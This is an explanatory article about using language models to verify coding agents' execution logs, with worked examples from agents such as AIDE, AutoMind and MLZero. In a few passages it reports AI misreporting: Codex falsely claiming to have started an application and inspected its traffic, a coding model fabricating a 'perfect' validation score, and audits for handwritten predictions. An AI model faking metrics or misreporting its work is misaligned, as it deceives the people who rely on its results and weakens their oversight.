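# Language models as verifiers of coding agents' execution logs

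## Why ask a language model to read a program's log?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a program, runs it, and uses the result to choose what to write next. Most of that result is text that the program prints, such as progress messages, scores and errors, which the agent's software saves in an execution log. To decide whether the run went well, many agents use a second language-model call, the verifier, which receives the task description, the code and the log. The verifier reports whether the program had a bug, what it scored, and sometimes whether it overfitted or failed to write a required file.

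The practice is best documented in agents that build machine-learning models. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a much-copied agent of the same name as a search through possible programs. AIDE keeps every program it has run as a candidate, together with its score. A short hard-coded rule picks the next step. Until there are enough first attempts, the model drafts a new program from scratch. After that, if a candidate is broken and has repair attempts left, the model debugs it. Otherwise the model makes one change to the best working candidate, so that any difference in score has a single cause. At the end, AIDE submits the candidate with the best score. Later agents such as AutoMind build on the same design.

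The rule depends on whether each candidate program is broken and how well it scored. Jiang and colleagues write the score as a function *h* that assigns a number to each program *s*, and the goal as finding the program with the highest *h*(*s*). This formulation takes *h* as given. In the working system, as *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the program computes and prints its own validation score, and a language model reads the output and returns a bug flag and the score. If the model misreads the output, the search continues with a wrong bug flag or score.

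### One task and its data

Suppose a telephone company wants to know which customers will cancel. It supplies a table, train.csv, with 10,000 past customers and a column recording whether each one cancelled. A second table, test.csv, has 2,500 other customers and lacks that column. The agent must write a program that learns to predict the missing column, prints a validation score, and saves its predictions for test.csv in submission.csv. In both tables 73% of customers stayed, so a program that always predicts "stayed" is right 73% of the time.

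Real benchmarks look much like this. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, into tasks for agents. Under its instructions, an agent must save a submission.csv at one exact path and fails the attempt if it leaves no file there.

The program in the telephone task splits the 10,000 labelled customers into 8,000 for training data and 2,000 for validation data. It fits its model to the training data and uses the validation data to check how well the model does on customers it has not learned from. The company withholds the labels of the 2,500 test customers. The test score, the model's score on those customers, is the true result, and neither the program nor the agent's search may use it.

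The split exists because of overfitting. A flexible model can memorise its training data, including chance patterns, and then do badly on new customers. The usual symptom is a training score far above the validation score. The search can also overfit. If an agent tries a hundred candidates and keeps the one with the best validation score, it is partly selecting for luck on those 2,000 customers.

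### Four logs and one exit code

When a program ends, it returns an exit code, a number from 0 to 255, to the software that started it. By the most common convention, 0 means success and 1 means failure. The manual for the GNU C Library, which many Linux systems use, advises programmers to report only "very broad information about success or failure" this way. A Python program normally returns 1 if it stops on an unhandled error and 0 if it reaches its last line, whether or not its results are correct.

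Here are four runs of the telephone task. The first one crashed:

```
Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "solution.py", line 31, in <module>
    y = train["canceled"]
KeyError: 'canceled'
```

The table's column is named "cancelled", but the program looked for "canceled". The program exited with code 1, and the last line of the log shows the problem.

The second run lost most of its data:

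```
Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
Rows after removing incomplete records: 214
Training on 171 rows, validating on 43
Validation accuracy: 0.767
Saved submission.csv (2500 rows)
```

One column, a free-text note, is empty for nearly every customer. The program deleted every customer with an empty field, leaving 214. This is a silent bug, which makes the result wrong without stopping the program. The score was computed on 43 customers and has a standard error of about six percentage points, so although it looks respectable, it is hard to distinguish from the 73% that always guessing the same answer would give.

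The third run overfitted:

```
Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
Training on 8000 rows, validating on 2000
Training accuracy: 0.998
Validation accuracy: 0.741
Saved submission.csv (2500 rows)
```

The model has all but memorised the 8,000 training customers and has learned little that carries over to the rest.

The fourth run saved nothing:

```
Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
Training on 8000 rows, validating on 2000
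Training accuracy: 0.834
Validation accuracy: 0.812
Done. Predictions ready.
```

The program computed the predictions but ended without saving them. Generated code does fail this way. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of language models that write software for small embedded devices, describes scripts that printed a success message without saving their output, and some that reported the path of a file they had never written. The next program in the chain then failed because the file was missing.

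Only the crashed run has a nonzero exit code. An agent that relied on exit codes and printed scores would discard it, rank the other three by validation accuracy, and choose the run with no file, which earns nothing. If that run were excluded too, the agent would choose the run that trained on 171 customers.

Ko and colleagues ran AIDE with five language models on 17 Kaggle tasks and kept the records of 497,056 programs. Of these, 52.3% crashed, 7.0% timed out or stopped on an interrupt, and 40.7% ran cleanly. With these mostly small models, an exit code and a clock are therefore enough to identify more than half of the programs as failures, using almost no computation. But 202,408 programs ran cleanly and only 199,081 wrote a submission, so at least 3,327 clean runs left no file. By the same subtraction, at least 8,846 clean runs had no usable validation score. A program with a silent bug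 and a plausible score is counted in these figures as an ordinary clean run. An exit code of 0 also becomes less informative as models get better at writing code that doesn't crash.

### Why not write rules for the log?

The obvious next step is a program that searches the log for known patterns. Programmers usually do this with regular expressions, formulas that describe the shape of a piece of text, such as "the words *Validation accuracy*, a colon, a number". The trouble is that the agent writes a new program at every step, and each program may report its score differently:

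```
Validation accuracy: 0.812
val_acc=0.812 (best epoch 7, last epoch 0.794)
Fold 5/5: 0.826 | CV mean 0.812 +/- 0.011
Error rate on held-out rows: 18.8%
```

All four lines report the same result. A rule that takes the last number on the line returns 0.812, 0.794, 0.011 and 18.8.

Engineers who run large computer systems have long known about this problem. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on log analysis with language models and explains where rules work well. The header of a log line (time, severity, component) comes from a standard library and changes slowly, so regular expressions handle it well. Developers write the rest of the line freely, mix words with values, and reword it as the code changes. Methods that depend on frequent patterns do worst on rare messages, which are often the ones that explain a failure. According to *DeepParse* (2026), a paper on generating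 regular expressions automatically, one misplaced character is enough to make the extraction fail silently.

A language model can recognise that "error rate 18.8%" and "accuracy 0.812" are the same finding, and it can read the log alongside the code and the task description. Ma and colleagues also note that each call takes time and money, that a model can only read a limited amount of text, and that it can hallucinate, meaning it makes statements with no basis in the log. Some logs have no single correct reading, and Ko and colleagues discarded 13,121 of 602,741 distinct runs because they could not determine the validation score unambiguously.

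One could instead fix the format in advance so that no interpretation is needed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did roughly this in autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation metric improves. Fortune (2026) reports that one analyst calls this recipe "the Karpathy Loop": one file to edit, one objectively testable metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes its success to using a single unambiguous number as the signal. This design is better where a task allows it, and no language model has to extract the score.

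Still, a fixed format only guarantees that software can find the score. The run that lost its data printed its score in the correct format. A rule that flags any program that drops more than half its rows would catch this bug, but it would also flag a program that had good reason to filter its data, and the next silent bug would need its own rule. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem in a very different system, a personal-assistant agent in daily use with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. A person looking at the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the agent's silent failures, while the checks mostly kept passing. That percentage comes from one developer's record of one system and may not apply elsewhere, but automatic checks in general cover only faults that somebody foresaw. Giving the log to a language model is an attempt to automate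 the work of a person who looks at the output and notices that something is off.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. A false accept is a faulty run that it passes, and a false reject is a sound run that it flags. Suppose a verifier reads 200 logs, and careful human checking later establishes which runs were faulty:

| | Flagged by the verifier | Passed by the verifier | Total |
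|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 40 | 10 (false accepts) | 50 |
| Sound runs | 15 (false rejects) | 135 | 150 |

The true positive rate is the share of faulty runs that the verifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, here 15 out of 150, or 10%. These definitions treat "faulty" as the positive finding, as a medical test treats illness. Some papers treat "correct" as the positive finding, so their false positives are false accepts, meaning faulty runs that the verifier accepts. It therefore helps to check which convention a figure follows.

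Accuracy alone doesn't show how well a verifier detects faults. This verifier is right in 175 of 200 cases, or 87.5%, but one that passed every run without reading it would still score 75%, with a true positive rate of zero. How much a flag can be trusted also depends on how common faults are. In the table, 40 of the 55 flags are correct. If only 10 of the 200 runs were faulty and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, the verifier would flag 8 faulty runs and 19 sound ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

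The two mistakes have different consequences. After a false reject, the agent spends its next steps repairing a program that already worked, and each repair may mean training a model again. After a false accept, a broken candidate stays in the running. If the fault also inflates its score, the agent will prefer it to correct ones, build on it, and perhaps submit it. With ten false accepts among 145 passed runs, the chance of picking one can therefore be higher than ten in 145, because the agent picks the highest score rather than a random run.

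### Steering a search and auditing a finished run

The verifier in AIDE works inside the agent's loop, where it reads one run and decides whether the agent debugs that candidate, improves it or leaves it alone. Other verifiers read logs after the agent has finished, to check whether the reported result can be trusted. Chan and colleagues used both kinds in MLE-bench. They changed AIDE's loop to track whether each program produces a submission.csv and to mark those that don't as buggy. After the runs, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check the code and logs of all medal-winning submissions for cheating, such as writing the predictions by hand instead of training a model. It flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions from AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview model for handwritten predictions. Human reviewers found that all the flags were false alarms.

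The audit could tolerate false alarms because a person checked its flags. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a search for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should aim above all to miss none, because a person can easily check a handful of flags. But in a loop that reads hundreds of logs overnight, nobody removes the false alarms, and the agent acts on each one.

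An auditor also looks for evidence of how the agent reached its result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail grade discards this evidence; an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the patch from the project's history. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) surveys tools for this work, including Docent and Inspect Scout. The agent's own closing summary is poor evidence of what it did. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex falsely claimed to have started an application and inspected its network traffic. A user could discover this only by comparing the claim with the configuration and the record of tool calls.

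An audit cannot fix the run it examines. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used Docent on its logs and found that one agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. The evaluation of that agent was already complete, and the agent had to be dropped from the analysis.

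## What is the verifier shown, and what happens to its answer?

AIDE calls its verifier once after every run. The prompt first gives the model the role of a Kaggle grandmaster (the highest rank on the competition site) who has written code for the task and must now evaluate its output, look for bugs and report the findings. The prompt then includes the task description, the complete program and the execution log.

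In the telephone task, the verifier would read only the company's instructions, the Python file and the printed lines. It could not open train.csv or look for submission.csv on the disk. Jiang and colleagues give the model that writes the code a preview of the data, with details such as row counts and column names, but they omit this preview from the verifier's prompt. They also omit the scores of earlier candidates, so if twenty programs have scored about 0.81 and the next one prints 0.97, the verifier cannot notice the jump.

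AutoMind, a later agent for the same kind of task, uses nearly the same prompt, which Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) print in full in *AutoMind*. The assigned role is now "expert machine learning engineer" instead of grandmaster, and the inputs are again the task, the code and the log. Both prompts contain the words "You have written code to solve this task". This is untrue under AutoMind's published settings, because the model under test, such as o3-mini or DeepSeek-V3, writes the plans and the code, while GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheaper OpenAI model, always does the verifying. Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier when they ran AIDE for comparison. They do not report trying the prompt without this false statement.

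### The fields of the answer

The verifier's prompt comes with a function definition, which lists named fields with a type and a description for each. The model answers by filling in these fields instead of writing free prose, so the agent's software can use the answer directly. The function is called submit_review in AIDE and submission_verify in AutoMind.

| Field | AIDE | AutoMind |
|---|---|---|
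| is_bug | True if the log shows that the run failed or had a bug | Same |
| is_overfitting | None | True if the log shows overfitting, a validation score much worse than the training score, or a rising validation loss |
| has_csv_submission | None | True if the code saves the test predictions as submission.csv in the ./submission/ folder |
| summary | A proposed fix if there is a bug, otherwise two or three sentences on the findings | Two or three sentences on the findings, or a note that there was a bug or no proper submission.csv; no fix needed |
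| metric | The validation score if the code ran successfully, otherwise null | Same |
| lower_is_better | True for scores such as squared error, false for scores such as accuracy | Same |

For the telephone run that trained on 171 customers, an AIDE verifier that missed the problem might return this:

```
{
  "is_bug": false,
  "summary": "The model reached a validation accuracy of 0.767 ...",
  "metric": 0.767,
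  "lower_is_better": false
}
```

Neither function definition specifies what counts as a bug. The verifier must use the same true-or-false field for a harmless warning, a badly chosen model and a corrupted data set, and has no field for doubt. The description of is_bug also directs the verifier to the log, although some faults are visible only in the code. For has_csv_submission, the verifier instead infers from the code whether the program saves a file, and the description instructs it to assume that the folder exists and is writable.

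The order of the fields may also matter. Language models write their answers from left to right, and both definitions list is_bug before summary. A model that fills in the fields in that order gives its verdict before writing any explanation.

The metric field's definition is slightly contradictory. The field is required and its type is "number", but its description specifies null when the code has failed. Software that strictly enforces types would reject null, so the model would have to supply a number for a run that produced none.

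### How the coding prompt shapes the log

The agent's other prompts determine much of what the verifier can see, because they tell the coding model what to print. AutoMind's coding prompt asks for the validation score and forbids progress bars. *ML-Agents Tips & Lessons Learned (AutoMind + MLE-Bench)* (2025), a blog post by AutoMind's developers, explains that progress bars can fill a log with thousands of lines of refresh characters, which use up the limited amount of text a model can read and make its later steps worse.

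For complicated plans the restriction goes much further. AutoMind has a model rate the complexity of each plan from 1 to 5. If the rating is above a threshold, the agent splits the program into steps and has the coding model write and run them one at a time. The prompt for this mode tells the model to print nothing except the evaluation metric and a brief completion message. A program that followed this instruction would reduce the log of the second telephone run to something like this:

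```
Validation accuracy: 0.767
Training and prediction complete.
```

The line that revealed the problem by reporting 214 remaining rows is gone. The verifier could still see in the code that a command deletes incomplete records, but not how many it had deleted. The overfitted run's output would likewise omit the training accuracy, so the verifier would have nothing to compare the validation accuracy with. Here is_overfitting depends on evidence that the coding prompt has suppressed. This may be the usual case, since 12 of the 15 benchmark tasks that Luo and colleagues rated scored above the threshold.

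### From the answer to a label

AIDE's software combines the verifier's answer with one fact that it has established by itself, namely whether Python raised an exception. In one published version of the source code, the rule amounts to this:

```
buggy = (is_bug is true)
        or (the program raised an exception)
        or (metric is missing)
```

A candidate is treated as buggy if any one of these conditions is true, and it then receives the worst possible score. Otherwise, its score is the number in the metric field, and lower_is_better specifies whether lower or higher numbers are better.

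Because of the second condition, a program that crashed is rejected whatever the verifier answers. If a program ran to the end, the verifier can reject it either by setting is_bug to true or by failing to return a score. A correct program that prints its result in a form the verifier doesn't recognise therefore gets the same label as a broken one.

Before it applies the rule, the same version of the code discards any metric that Python has not stored as a floating-point number, the type for numbers with a decimal point. A typical Python parser stores 0.812 and 1.0 as floating-point numbers but 1 as an integer, so if the verifier reports a perfect accuracy as 1, AIDE discards the score and labels the run buggy. Perfect scores are rare and deserve suspicion anyway, but on some tasks every score is a large number. In the AutoMind developers' post, the best result on a task about predicting volcanic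 eruptions is an error of 3,558,531. If the verifier rounded such an error to a whole number, AIDE would label a sound run buggy. Accepting both types of number would fix the problem, and other versions of AIDE may already do so.

AutoMind's rule is less clear. Luo and colleagues call a candidate valid if its metric "can be correctly computed" and buggy otherwise. Their debugging prompt describes the earlier program as one that had a bug or did not produce a submission.csv, which suggests that a missing file also makes a candidate buggy. Neither the definition nor the prompt mentions overfitting. The README in the developers' code repository, zjunlp's *AutoMind*, describes the search as built on AIDE's framework but does not explain the is_overfitting field. Under the published definition, the telephone run with 99.8% training accuracy and 74.1% validation accuracy would be valid, because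 its metric can be computed. The effect, if any, of a true is_overfitting value on AutoMind's search is undocumented.

### Copying out the score

The search ranks candidates by the metric field, which Luo and colleagues define as the validation score extracted from the terminal output. Their coding prompt also requires the program to save the score in a file named eval_metric.txt. Ordinary code could read this file without a language model, but they do not describe comparing the saved score with the verifier's number.

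The verifier often has to choose among several numbers. A log may contain a score for every pass through the training data, and the best pass is seldom the last. AIDE's field description refers to "the validation metric" without specifying which score to use. If the verifier reports the best score for one candidate and the last score for another, the search compares them as if they were equivalent, and the gap between best and last can easily exceed the gain from a real improvement.

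Inconsistent units are a worse hazard. Suppose nine programs print accuracies between 0.75 and 0.83 and a tenth prints "Validation accuracy: 81.2%". If the verifier returns 81.2 for the tenth, that program ranks far above the others, and no program whose accuracy is recorded as a fraction can overtake it. AIDE's code does not check whether the number is in a plausible range or appears in the log at all. The verifier also sets lower_is_better again for every candidate, although the direction depends only on the task and a person could set it once.

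Some later agents narrow the choice by specifying what the program must print. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tell the coding model to print a five-fold cross-validation score. The program divides the labelled data into five parts, trains five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the five results on the parts left out. In the telephone task, each of the 10,000 customers would be used for validation once. GPT-4o then extracts the score from the log with Structured Outputs, an OpenAI feature that forces the reply to fit the declared fields. This guarantees that the metric field holds a number, but not that it is the right number.

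### What the search does with the verdict

After each run, AutoMind's search policy chooses the next step as follows:

1. If there are fewer than five first drafts, write another draft.
2. Otherwise, with probability *H*<sub>debug</sub>, pick a buggy candidate at random and debug it, provided that there is one.
3. Otherwise, with probability 0.8, improve the valid candidate with the best score.
4. Otherwise, improve a valid candidate chosen at random.
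5. If there is nothing to debug or improve, write a new draft.

AutoMind debugs only buggy candidates without descendants, so repairs form a chain in which each attempt starts from the previous one. When the chain reaches its maximum depth, AutoMind marks the last candidate as dead and stops debugging it. AIDE's policy is similar, except that it always improves the best candidate, while AutoMind sometimes improves a random one.

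Luo and colleagues set the debugging probability to 1 and the maximum depth to 5. With a probability of 1, the agent always debugs first and makes improvements only when no buggy candidate is still eligible.

The next step receives the verifier's verdict but not the reasons for it. AIDE asks its verifier to propose a fix for any bug and stores the proposal with the candidate, but its debugging prompt contains only the task, the code, the log and the statement that the previous solution had a bug. AutoMind's debugging prompt adds the plan and an analysis of the data but also leaves out the verifier's summary. This matters little after a crash, because the log ends with an error message. But when the verifier correctly detects that a program threw away 98% of its data, the model repairing the program gets a log with no error message and must find the fault again.

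When a candidate passes, AIDE's verifier may be the only reader of its log, because the prompt for improving a program contains the code but not the log. The prompt does include a memory of earlier attempts, which Toledo and colleagues describe as a running summary of designs, scores and notes, so a misread score can also influence what the model proposes next. This influence seems to matter little, since AIDE won medals at almost the same rate when they switched its memory off. AutoMind and the agents that Toledo and colleagues built do show the old log to the model that improves a program, so a second model could notice what the verifier missed.

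### What a false reject costs

Suppose AutoMind's verifier flags a sound program. The agent must then debug it, and the debugging model, which has been told that the program has a bug, will change something. The agent runs the new version and the verifier checks the new log. If the new version passes, the false alarm has added one run. If not, the agent tries again, up to five times.

Let *r* be the probability that the verifier flags the next version as well, and assume that the repairs do no damage. The expected number of wasted runs is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴. For a program that takes two hours, out of AutoMind's total of 24, the cost comes to:

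| Chance of another false flag (*r*) | Expected repair runs | Hours | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 16% |
| 100% | 5 | 10 | 42% |

*r* is probably higher than the verifier's ordinary false positive rate. The same model reads a nearly identical program and log under the same prompt, so whatever misled it the first time may well still be there. The whole-number trap is an extreme case, because if the task's scores are whole numbers and the verifier reports them that way, every repair fails for the same reason.

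If the verifier keeps rejecting a sound draft, repairs can take up a large part of the search. At two hours a run, the budget allows 12 runs, of which the agent would normally spend five on drafts and seven on improvements. In the worst case, five of those seven go to repairing the sound draft, leaving two for improvements. AutoMind allows a single run to take up to nine hours, so on heavy tasks even one unnecessary repair can use more than a third of the budget. On tasks where a program trains in minutes, five repairs use very little of it.

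The agent also loses the flagged program, which keeps the worst possible score and can never become the submission, even if it was the best program of the search. A repaired version may do as well, since AutoMind's debugging prompt includes an instruction to keep everything unrelated to the fix, but this isn't guaranteed.

Other agents' debugging limits bound the loss differently. Luo and colleagues ran AIDE for comparison with a maximum debugging depth of 20. Toledo and colleagues stop a debugging cycle after 10 candidates or 12 hours, whichever comes first, to keep one candidate from consuming all the resources, though 12 hours is still half of their agents' total time.

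### What a false accept costs

A false accept does harm when the fault inflates the program's score, for example when the program accidentally trains on its validation data. If the faulty program scores badly, accepting it makes no difference. The telephone run that trained on 171 customers scored 0.767, and an agent that also has a sound candidate at 0.812 will ignore it.

Suppose a search produces three candidates with inflated scores, and the verifier detects each one independently with a probability of 80%. The chance that it catches all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so at least one survives in the other 49% of cases. Because the agent submits the candidate with the highest score, it will submit a surviving inflated candidate that outscores every sound one, however many sound candidates there are.

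The chance that at least one faulty candidate survives rises with the number of faulty candidates, reaching 89% with ten. To keep that chance to 5%, the verifier would have to detect 98.3% of the faults with three faulty candidates and 99.5% with ten.

This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the verifier's mistakes are independent. Three programs descended from the same parent may share a fault, and a verifier that recognises it in one will probably recognise it in the others. If the verifier always caught either all three or none, the chance of a faulty program surviving would be 20%. But the calculation is too optimistic in treating the number of faulty candidates as fixed. Once a candidate with an inflated score ranks first, AutoMind directs 80% of its improvement steps to it, and AIDE directs all of them. Its descendants inherit the fault unless a change happens to remove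 it, and a descendant without the fault looks worse because its score drops.

AIDE's code also evaluates each run only once and does not revisit the verdict. After a false reject, the verifier can still evaluate repaired versions of the run, but a false accept stands until the end of the search, even if the verifier later finds the same fault in a descendant.

AutoMind's developers saw this happen on a task about finding salt deposits in seismic images, where a program reported a "perfect" score that the coding model had made up instead of measuring. According to their post, the tree search locked onto this program and stopped making progress elsewhere. The verifier had both the code and the log in its prompt, so in principle it could have noticed that nothing in the program computed the score. The developers responded by changing the coding model's prompts, which now forbid it, in capital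 letters, to hard-code or fake the metric. The post does not report how often fabricated scores occurred before or after the change.

Choosing the candidate with the highest validation score hurts results even without any fault, because a high score is partly luck. On 22 of MLE-bench's tasks, Toledo and colleagues let their agents search by validation score as usual, but then picked the final candidate by its test score, which no real agent could do. The share of attempts that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the search had often found a better program than the one it would have submitted.

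### The missing experiment

One could measure how much the verifier contributes to an agent's results by removing it, or by replacing it with the exit code and a simple rule for reading the score, and then running the agent again. Luo and colleagues do not report such an experiment. They kept the verifier and tested two other parts of AutoMind on five tasks of medium difficulty. Removing the agent's library of expert knowledge reduced the share of human competitors it outperformed by 11.8%. Making the agent write every program in one go reduced that share by 13.2% and the share of valid submissions by 27.6%.

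AutoMind's comparison with AIDE also doesn't show whether the extra fields help. In the paper's own runs, both agents used GPT-4.1 mini to read the logs. Their prompts differ by the extra fields, but the agents also differ in their knowledge, coding method and debugging depth, any of which could explain AutoMind's lead.

Toledo and colleagues tested AIDE's components more systematically, comparing search methods and sets of prompts for drafting, debugging and improving. With AIDE's original prompts, more sophisticated search methods brought no gain. With new prompts and AIDE's simple search, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. GPT-4o read the logs in every configuration, so these results also don't measure the value of that step.

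Such an experiment would need many runs. The AutoMind developers' post describes nearly identical set-ups that beat anywhere from 29% to 100% of the human competitors on a task about the stability of Covid vaccines. AutoMind's results come from three runs per task. With this much variation, three runs could reveal only a very large effect of the verifier.

### How later agents changed the design

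Researchers have changed the verifier's prompt little and have mostly redesigned what happens to the score afterwards. Toledo and colleagues call their version the analysis step, and its prompt differs from AIDE's by only a few words. MLZero, another agent for machine-learning tasks, asks its verifier to choose between FINISH and FIX.

One change is to let a score influence more of the search. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, and Toledo and colleagues both use Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. The agent arranges its candidates in a tree, with each program below the one it came from, and starts from the top. At every fork it follows the branch *v* with the highest value of

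*Q*(*v*) + *c* · √(ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*v*))

Here *Q*(*v*) is the average score of the programs tried in that branch, *N* counts the visits, and *c* sets how strongly the agent favours branches it has rarely tried. After each run, the agent passes the new score up the tree and updates every average along the path. The second term helps keep the agent from fixating on one candidate, because a branch becomes more attractive the longer the agent neglects it. But a wrong score distorts the averages of all its ancestors, whereas AIDE would attach it to only one program.

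Toledo and colleagues also rescale all scores so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which makes one misread unit more harmful. In the earlier example, where one accuracy is read as 81.2 and the rest are between 0.75 and 0.83, the misread program's score becomes 1 and the best correctly read program's becomes 0.001. This leaves almost no difference between the scores of the correctly read programs. Their evolutionary agent keeps a small population of programs and picks parents in proportion to their scores, so with a population of five it would choose the misread program more than 99% of the time.

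ML-Master has a rule that happens to limit the damage from inflated scores. The agent counts its attempts to improve a candidate that don't gain enough over the best program on the same path, and it stops expanding that candidate once the count passes a limit. A program with a falsely perfect score cannot improve, so the search would eventually move to other candidates, although the false score remains on record.

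*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) departs further from AIDE. Its system runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, one of which passed peer review at a workshop. Each program saves its measurements in data files, and the system plots them and gives the plots to a model that can interpret images. If the model finds a problem, the system labels the program buggy. Plots can reveal things that a short log does not show, such as a validation loss that starts to climb halfway through training. But these problems include unclear labels and missing legends, so a badly drawn chart can send a sound experiment to debugging.

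The AI Scientist-v2 also chooses the best candidate on more than its score, using a language model to weigh the scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The newsletter codepointer's walkthrough of the source code, *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* (2026), notes that the prompt for this choice includes a warning not to trust the validation loss too much, because candidates may differ in what they optimise. The system then runs the winner again with three different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance elements of training. A score that came from a lucky start will usually drop in the new runs, but they don't reveal training on the validation data, because that fault is in the code and repeats every time.

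MLE-STAR includes explicit checks for data leakage, according to the survey of earlier agents in *ScienceFlow* (2026). In the agent of *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a language model replaces the fixed rule that selects the next candidate. The model sees a compact list of all candidates with their scores and hypotheses, and it can call up the code, training curves and printed output of any of them. It can therefore reread a log long after the run and compare it with later results. Whether it rereads a log may still depend on the recorded score, because the model sees the list before it decides which runs to inspect. AIRA_2, the successor to the agents of Toledo and colleagues, addresses the source of the problem by no longer letting candidates report their own scores.

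## How does it find bugs that did not stop the program?

When a faulty program runs to its last line, the verifier can look for the bug by comparing the printed numbers with each other, with the code, and with what is plausible for the task. It has only ordinary output to work from, without the error message that usually points to the fault after a crash.

### One log, line by line

This invented run of the telephone task has several faults. The program trains a small neural network and a model made of decision trees, then submits the predictions of whichever scores better.

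```
 1  Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
 2  Warning: dropped 1900 rows with unreadable dates
 3  Training on 6480 rows, validating on 1620
 4  Network before training: loss 0.693
 5  Network epoch 1/50: loss 0.583
 6  Network epoch 2/50: loss nan
 7  Network stopped early after epoch 6/50
 8  Network validation accuracy: 0.730
 9  Trees validation accuracy: 1.000
10  Saved submission.csv from trees (2500 rows)
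11  Total time: 4 s
```

Lines 1 to 3 are consistent. The program started with 10,000 labelled rows, dropped 1,900 with unreadable dates, and split the remaining 8,100 rows 80 to 20. It therefore lost 19% of its labelled data at one known step and none elsewhere. This may or may not be a bug. If the company once changed its date format, the program has discarded every customer from one period, and a small change would recover them. Line 10 shows that the submission covers all 2,500 test customers, so if test.csv also has unreadable dates, the program must have filled them in somehow, and the model was not trained on any such rows.

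**Line 4** is reassuring. A classifier that has learned nothing should give each of the *C* possible answers equal probability, which gives a loss of ln *C*. For two answers, that is ln 2, or about 0.693. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a library of sanity checks for neural networks, includes a test for this value.

**Line 5** shows the loss a network would get if it gave every customer the same 27% chance of cancelling, since −0.73 ln 0.73 − 0.27 ln 0.27 = 0.583. This network has probably learned only the overall cancellation rate, not how customers differ. That is normal after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but it would be a bad sign after twenty.

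**Line 6** contains NaN, "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Once NaN enters a model's weights, the model's outputs generally become NaN too. The line shows when training failed but not why, because a missing value in the data, a learning rate that is too high and a defective chip can all produce NaN. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how much work the diagnosis can take on a large cluster. Engineers first test the GPUs and the network. If those pass, every machine runs one training step of a reference model on the same fixed input, and the engineers remove any machine whose output differs by even one bit. They retry the job and roll back recent changes only after these tests.

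At **line 7**, the program stopped training because its loss was undefined (NaN). In Python, testing whether NaN is lower than the best loss so far always returns false, so the program treated the loss as no longer improving. Without line 6, line 7 would look harmless, since many programs stop training when the loss no longer improves.

The comparison NaN > 0.5 is also false, so the program predicted "stayed" for everyone. Its accuracy on **line 8**, 0.730, is therefore exactly the share of customers who stayed. To recognise 0.730 as chance level, the verifier needs to know that share, and AIDE's verifier gets no preview of the data. Some metrics, such as the AUC, avoid this problem. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random customer who cancelled above a random one who stayed, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of customers.

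The perfect score on line 9 is the most serious problem, because the submission comes from this model. The score is suspicious because people cancel for reasons that no table records, and other programs reach about 0.81 on this task. Either a column that gives away the answer or an error in the scoring code could explain it, but the log doesn't show which.

The verifier can infer almost nothing from **line 11**. A small model can process a few thousand rows in four seconds, but a program that appears to finish fifty epochs over 25,000 photographs in that time has skipped most of its work. The verifier must therefore estimate how long the code should take, which language models do badly. Ko and colleagues asked models to predict the outcome of programs from the code, the data description and the time limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, identified only 21% of the 81 runs that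 had timed out or stopped on an interrupt.

Ordinary software can check some of these lines. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes tools such as DeepLocalize, which collect measurements during training and check them against fixed rules. One of DeepLocalize's diagnoses is "Model Does Not Learn", which suggests a badly chosen learning rate. A language model is more useful for lines 2, 9 and 10, where the inference depends on the task's subject matter.

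### MLZero's two-stage test

*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Amazon Web Services that uses both kinds of check in sequence. A component called the executer runs the program and first checks its exit code. An exit code of zero is necessary for success but not sufficient, so the executer also passes the task, a description of the data, the code and the output to a language model, which must answer FINISH or FIX.

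FINISH means the run was completely successful and met all requirements. FIX covers errors, other issues and performance problems. The prompt includes a reminder that code can run without errors and still have faulty logic, so the verifier may choose FIX even when a run appears successful. The verifier also writes a brief analysis for the model that will repair the program.

This verifier gets more information than AIDE's. The data description lists column names and the first few rows of each file. The prompt also separates standard output from standard error, where Python prints warnings by default. But the component that reads the data files counts their rows only in a detailed mode, which the default configuration turns off. If the telephone program printed "Training on 171 rows" without mentioning the original 10,000, the data description would probably not include that number either.

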